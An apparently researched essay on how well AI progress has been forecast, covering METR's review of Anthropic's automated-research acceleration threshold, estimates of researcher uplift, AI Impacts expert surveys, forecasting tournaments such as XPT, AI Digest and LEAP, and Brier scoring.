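Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, who works at METR, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if this is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the hidden evidence, but thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

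METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

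Cotra's reading fits the wording of the policy well, because the policy counts expected progress and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Whether the rate has doubled is less certain. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The true ratio is higher than METR's if AI was already helping in that period, and lower if the period was unusually slow for Anthropic, which METR considers possible.

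The figure of 1.4 is the best public reason for doubt. METR got it by including models from all developers, and METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI contributed a speed-up of 1.32. That is only just above what Greenblatt had expected, and it would give forecasters little reason to change their dates.

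Reasoning models are a weaker alternative explanation. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to them began in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they can't easily explain why progress sped up further after October 2025.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need an uplift of roughly 10 to explain a doubled pace. In October the company's staff reported an average uplift of about 12, above Cotra's figure. They reported it by choosing emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly.

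In April, Greenblatt explained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an uplift of 4 would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee, without any AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought an uplift that large was very unlikely at the time.

Code output provides other evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code would still imply an uplift above 2 for researchers in every economic model he tried. His calculation assumes each line is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

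An economist would test a claim about AI uplift by asking what people would give up to keep the AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) applies this test to the claim that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 7 times as fast. In the model Tadepalli uses, this speedup is worth about as much as having 7² = 49 times as many researchers, because large teams work less efficiently. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, but Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept that trade.

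OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this implies an uplift of √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12.

This comparison overstates the gap, because the answer measures the gain over GPT-5.2, an older AI that was already useful, while the Slack polls and Cotra's calculation concern the gain over working without AI. But even if GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.2 times as fast, the total speedup would be only about 1.6, far below 7 or 12. Either Anthropic's researchers get far more from AI than OpenAI's do, or something else explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

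Tadepalli suggests that the other cause is compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. This seems the most serious gap in the public case for 80%, though the redacted evidence may cover it.

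### From faster research to transformative AI

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

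Google DeepMind's recent progress counts somewhat against the idea that the company with the best internal AI is pulling steadily ahead. In the spring, DeepMind's best public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but by November they had largely caught up. Tadepalli argues that this would be surprising if the leader were pulling away. DeepMind might still be behind on unreleased models, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

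Lifland and colleagues expect AI that is superhuman at AI research to lead quickly to AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything. Many people who expect a longer wait dispute this step. An AI that improves AI very quickly may still need data on how to run a hospital, negotiate a contract or manage a building site, and faster programming doesn't reduce the time needed to collect it. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company, so its estimate doesn't help resolve this disagreement, even if it is exactly right.

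## Surveys of AI researchers

Anyone building a timeline model has to choose the requirement and the growth rate. People who run surveys instead ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work. Researchers know the technology well, but their predictions have often been poor. The field's founders greatly overestimated progress, while researchers surveyed more recently have mostly underestimated it.

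### Early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

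Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years after Simon's deadline, and machines still can't do all the work that people do. But people quote these predictions because they failed badly, so the predictions may not be typical of what researchers expected at the time.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a wider range of predictions in "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012). Of the 257 predictions about AI they collected, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as those still open. If people say "about 20 years" whatever the year, their predictions contain almost no information about when AI will arrive.

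Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 62 predictions by experts looked no different from 33 by non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, found that this comparison was mistaken because the spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that marked predictions based on "expert authority", which could include a non-expert citing an expert and leave out an expert who gave an argument. They agreed that this was an error. The news site BreezyScroll still repeated a version of the claim when reporting on a much later survey. The finding about 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

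### Who answers the surveys

Unlike collections of published predictions, surveys can include researchers who would never have written a prediction down. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI less strictly than later surveys did. Some respondents were attending conferences on AGI and may have been unusually optimistic about it.

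AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two went to authors from two leading conferences, and almost all the questions were identical, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) replied.

Because so many people didn't reply, those who did might have unusual views. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so strong views about AI risk were less likely to affect who replied. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Another large survey of AI researchers got replies from only 4% of the people invited.

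AI Impacts also looked up details about people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. If everyone had replied, the survey would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

### How many answers become one date

The HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents give a probability for each of three fixed years, while others give a year for each of three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of the probability that HLMI has arrived by a given year.

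Analysts then fit a smooth curve through each person's points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years and 20% within 20 years. If the probability keeps rising by 10 percentage points a decade, it reaches 50% after 50 years. A constant 1.1% chance of HLMI arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived, fits the two answers almost as well, but the probability then reaches 50% after about 63 years.

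AI Impacts combines the researchers' curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 95%, 30% and 25%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2050, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. Using the middle probability for each year would give a later date. The "median" dates that people quote from these surveys are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle researcher's date.

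The table shows these dates for HLMI and for "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' average forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so they weren't simply repeating the same waiting time. The release of ChatGPT is probably the main reason the predicted date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, from 2060 to 2047, though AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from four more conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports an average forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

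AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and posted the report in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Answers that depend on the wording

People asked for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year tend to give later dates than people asked for the year it will reach a fixed probability. In 2016, for example, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of managing a certain image task said 2020, while those asked for the probability that AI would manage it by 2026 said 50%. AI Impacts assigns the wording at random, so the two groups should hold the same views on average. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such differences at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the change in the HLMI date from 2022 to 2023.

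The gap between HLMI and full automation is much larger (69 years in 2023). Respondents expect full automation later, even though machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time needed to put the machines to work, but that doesn't fit the question, which was about when machines "could be built" to do each job, whether or not anyone uses them.

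The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents answer the question about full automation after estimating dates for several specific occupations. Thinking about a particular job, such as surgeon, may bring to mind obstacles that the HLMI question's phrase "every task" does not. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved a year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Quoting 2047 as the view of AI researchers leaves out the later date they gave in answer to nearly the same question.

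Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, also finds it odd that respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. He argues that it would be vastly better immediately, because a machine that does everything better than people is unlikely to be only slightly better. AI must be vastly better at most tasks by then, since it would have mastered many of them long before HLMI. It needn't be vastly better at the last few, so the respondents' answer isn't strictly a contradiction, but 10% still seems low.

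Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and treats them as rough estimates. She thinks they are still useful because governments have to make decisions that depend on guesses about AI anyway. The forecasts also show that many people who work on AI take its risks seriously, which is true even if they are poor forecasters.

### Scoring the milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, and AI has now reached many of them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored 32 of them in 2023. The table shows a selection, with later outcomes added for the two mathematical milestones:

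| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
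| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Alexander concluded that the 2016 group had got the pace of progress "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than predicted and six later, and only one miss (Angry Birds) fell outside the researchers' range of uncertainty.

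The 2022 group did far worse. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than the group had predicted, and the group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three, including the poker victory, had already happened when the survey began. Respondents may have missed these because they assumed AI Impacts wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, but that can't explain the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

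Very few people answered both surveys, so this could mean that the first group were better forecasters. Alexander suggests instead that researchers give roughly the same waiting time whenever they are asked, because it sounds reasonable for a hard problem. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. If the researchers had kept their waiting times fixed, their dates would have moved six years later between the surveys. The median change was three years, halfway between that and no change.

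The medians support his suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022 half were exactly five years away. People who hadn't thought much about the particular task would probably give such round numbers. The round numbers also make the 2016 group's success look partly lucky, since several language abilities happened to arrive a few years before 2026.

The six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 group expected mostly involved language, programming and images. The six late ones included laundry and three kinds of video game. These errors cancel out in Alexander's count, so the equal numbers don't show that the group understood where progress would come from. The errors would mislead anyone who used the survey to plan for a particular use of AI. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly (0.1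 to 0.2) with the actual order.

The count also depends on who decides when AI has reached a milestone. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players, but Alexander counts beating the best StarCraft players as not yet done. A more generous judge would say that AI reached this milestone a year before the 2016 group's date. Alexander also counts transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video as reached when he scores the 2016 group, but as not reached when he scores the 2022 group. Counting both as not reached would lower the 2016 group's early milestones from six to four, while counting both as reached would raise the 2022 group's from nine to 11.

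The results on the mathematical milestones are less disputable. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The 2016 group had expected this in 2051. The 2022 group's date of 2027 was much closer, though still too late. By 2026 AI was also proving theorems worthy of the best journals, 40 years before the first group's date and 11 years before the second's. These results came after Alexander's 2023 verdict of "just right" and make it look too generous.

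### The Millennium problem

Respondents to the 2024 survey also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, which was 30 years away, as in Platt's law. AI solved a famous open problem 21 months after the survey.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof shows these equations can "blow up". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and that the work took 88 hours.

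A median of 2054 is consistent with some chance of success by 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median wait of 30 years would imply about a 4% chance within 21 months. Events that unlikely do happen, so this result alone wouldn't prove much. But the other mathematical milestones also came early, and so did every milestone that Alexander scored for the 2022 group. These misses aren't independent, since the same few advances in language models and reasoning explain most of them. They still suggest that researchers underestimated those advances and weren't mainly unlucky.

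People who followed AI closely did little better on this question. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The survey's median would still be more than 20 years too late under a stricter standard that waits for the prize to be paid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, requires publication and a two-year wait before it pays anyone, which would move the date by only a few years.

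It is less clear that the HLMI dates are too late by a similar amount. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the tasks AI masters last. Those may well be physical tasks, and the 2016 group's forecast for laundry was too early.

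## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to discourage careless answers by scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known, and often by paying those who score well. Researchers who answer surveys lose nothing by being careless. Many tournament participants are superforecasters, people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Even so, most of them have underestimated AI progress.

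### How scoring works

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores:

- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens;
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a worse average than that suggests that the forecaster would have done better to admit ignorance.

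Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% would raise the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, as would be the score for any other number except 70%. For numerical questions, such as next year's score on a benchmark, forecasters usually give a probability distribution, and similar rules reward them for putting more probability near the right answer.

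### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four yearly deadlines. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
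| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (expert knowledge) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began and 50.3% at the deadline. The forecasters had thought even 20% extremely unlikely, and the actual improvement in log-odds was about four times the predicted one. They were a little unlucky, because that last result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, their forecast would have looked much better.

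Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which partly explains their errors. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but that it would very probably have made no difference for MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without this limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety put only about a 25% chance on a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026, but AI reached 50.3% in 2022.

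In 2021, Steinhardt's own expectations were less accurate than those of the forecasters he was paying. He was surprised that they expected 52% on MATH by 2025, because that seemed too fast to him. He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and did well. He reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU.

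Experts looked worse than generalists in 2022 and better in 2023. Steinhardt attributes this to effort. The expert views he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, while those in 2023 were formal predictions with some money at stake. Selection could also explain the change, since experts who choose to register a forecast may know more than those who don't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

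In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise with 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The exercise had four stages over four months, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

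Of the 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
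| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. On that question, the experts would get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Both scores are terrible, and the gap between them looks small even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The Brier score barely distinguishes forecasters who thought an event very unlikely from those who thought it nearly impossible, which is a drawback when surprising events matter most.

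Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI but better on climate technology, which partly explains why the overall results were close. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were at least 30 times too high. One explanation is that experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field. If so, they did better on AI partly because optimistic forecasts were more accurate in that field.

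Typical participants in either group also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow changes or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that still wasn't enough to show that the median beat extending the trend.

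Discussion among participants didn't always improve the forecasts. The tournament's participants forecast that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and expected a $1 billion run by 2025. According to a reader of the tournament's full report, the experts had started with a much higher number and lowered it after talking to the other participants.

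### The AI Digest survey

The forecasters with the best reputation for predicting recent AI progress were mostly not superforecasters. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

| Question | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
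| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

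Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. About a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

Four more questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. Each asked whether a level would rise by the end of the year:

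| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than a forecast of 50% each time would get, because the forecast on weapons was inaccurate. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees that it had not done so. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also included giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

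That outcome was a judgement call. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reported that the organisers expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Leaving it out would have improved the average from 0.26 to 0.14. With so few questions, one decision by the judges determines whether the group seems to have known something about these risks.

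### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project, and panelists get new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The rest were economists, people working in industry, and research staff at policy think tanks.

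In that wave, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year and would add up to 50% by late 2036. AI solved one about a year after the panel answered. The panel's forecast put this much too late, but was far closer than the date of about 2054 in AI Impacts' survey, which didn't count AI that merely helped.

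The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon of any model by the end of the year. The latest figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while panelists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

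These medians were low even by past trends. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.7 by the end of the year at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, and to 5.8 at the faster rate since 2023. In the longer-range forecast, the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so the expert forecast implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, about three times METR's long-run figure. The measurements showed no sign of such a slowdown, though a forecaster could have had other reasons to expect one.

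LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50/80 = 62.5%, which is in about 2057.

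No official body decides whether AGI has been achieved, so some questions ask what a panel will agree on instead. This causes confusion. The institute had to correct its first report on LEAP because it had misdescribed one of these questions. Expecting 30% of panelists to choose an answer in 2030 is different from thinking the answer has a 30% chance of being right.

LEAP's panelists have raised their expectations for AI. The survey uses a scale of technological importance on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast of the level AI will reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, though 11% of panelists lowered their forecast by more than a point. A forecaster whose views already reflect all the evidence should revise them up about as often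 as down. Repeated increases would therefore suggest that the panel had started too low, but a single increase is only weak evidence of that.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

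Some forecasts were far too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. This was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median for revenue at the end of 2026, however, was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

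There is strong evidence that nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the ranking of forecasters by accuracy is less certain. In LEAP's eighth wave, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on both the eight-hour time horizon and AGI. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes, and if so, a ranking based on forecasts from 2025 is already out of date.

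The verdict on company leaders depends on grading them leniently. Todd says that if you had assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months, you would have done pretty well. But a prediction that takes 18 months instead of six is off by a factor of three, which is more than "a little" suggests. Leaders also choose what to predict, seldom give probabilities, and have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, so nobody can give them a Brier score or compare them properly with a panel that answers a fixed list of questions. They were right about the direction, and they had seen unreleased models.

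### Why one group looks so accurate

On FrontierMath, the AI Digest group clearly beat LEAP. Its median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, when newer models were available, Todd told LEAP to expect 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected even less.

Most of the AI Digest respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Such a group was likely to forecast well in a year of fast progress and might have done badly in a slow one.

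AI Digest's respondents also had easier questions than participants in the 2022 tournament. They forecast benchmark scores about a year ahead and could extrapolate from recent scores. The tournament participants had to forecast mathematics scores two years ahead and an Olympiad result three years ahead, before most of them had used a chatbot. But AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half.

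The survey's timing also made the forecasters look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The well-known 40% figure combines both groups, so their errors partly offset each other. If the survey had closed before the announcement, people would now cite it as another example of forecasters underestimating AI.

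Outdated starting figures also explain some of the misses. Respondents saw a best Cybench score of 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, which AI Digest hadn't noticed. The median forecast of 62% implies that the odds would rise from their level at 35% by a factor of about three. Applying the same increase in odds to 45% gives 71%, which removes almost half of the error. For revenue, the starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the forecast growth factor of 3.4 gives $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

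Steinhardt's contest may have suffered from the same effect. One participant recalled that Hypermind showed the current score next to each question and suspected this lowered less informed forecasters' answers. In the 2022 tournament, many superforecasters seem to have made their first MATH forecasts without knowing that AI had just reached 50%. They put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024.

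### From next year to transformative AI

The available evidence suggests that forecasters who are good at predicting next year's benchmarks are only slightly more trustworthy about transformative AI than other forecasters.

One reason is that the questions aren't independent. If the errors on n questions have a pairwise correlation of r, the questions provide about as much information about a forecaster's typical error as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), AI Digest's five benchmarks are equivalent to 1.7 independent questions, and a hundred such benchmarks would be equivalent to only about two. The real correlation may well be high, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. For example, the speed-up that came with reasoning models appeared on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was a test that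 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so developers had probably not trained for it. Anyone who expected reasoning models to work well would have been right on many benchmarks because of that one guess.

Distinguishing Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's would take roughly 85 independent questions like the one about Olympiad gold. If two such questions resolve each year, that would take more than 40 years.

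Direct tests have found no connection either. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of each risk to humanity by 2100 was close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as people who expected it later. With so few outcomes, a real connection would be hard to detect, so skill may still matter. But nobody can currently use the scores to decide whose long-range view to believe.

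Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about transformative AI. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ partly on how much benchmark progress matters, so even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle their argument. Forecasters who do well one year may also do poorly the next. Cotra came third out of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but her main forecast for 2026 lasted seven weeks.

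Many more scored forecasts are now available because AI systems can make them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) continually tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human scores all come from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair. A newer contest avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to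 be statistically significant.

The institute already uses AI to estimate the risk of catastrophe because human estimates vary widely, according to its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while Dario Amodei has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. But AI systems' track record comes from ordinary questions that are resolved soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how quickly this accuracy declines on other kinds of question.

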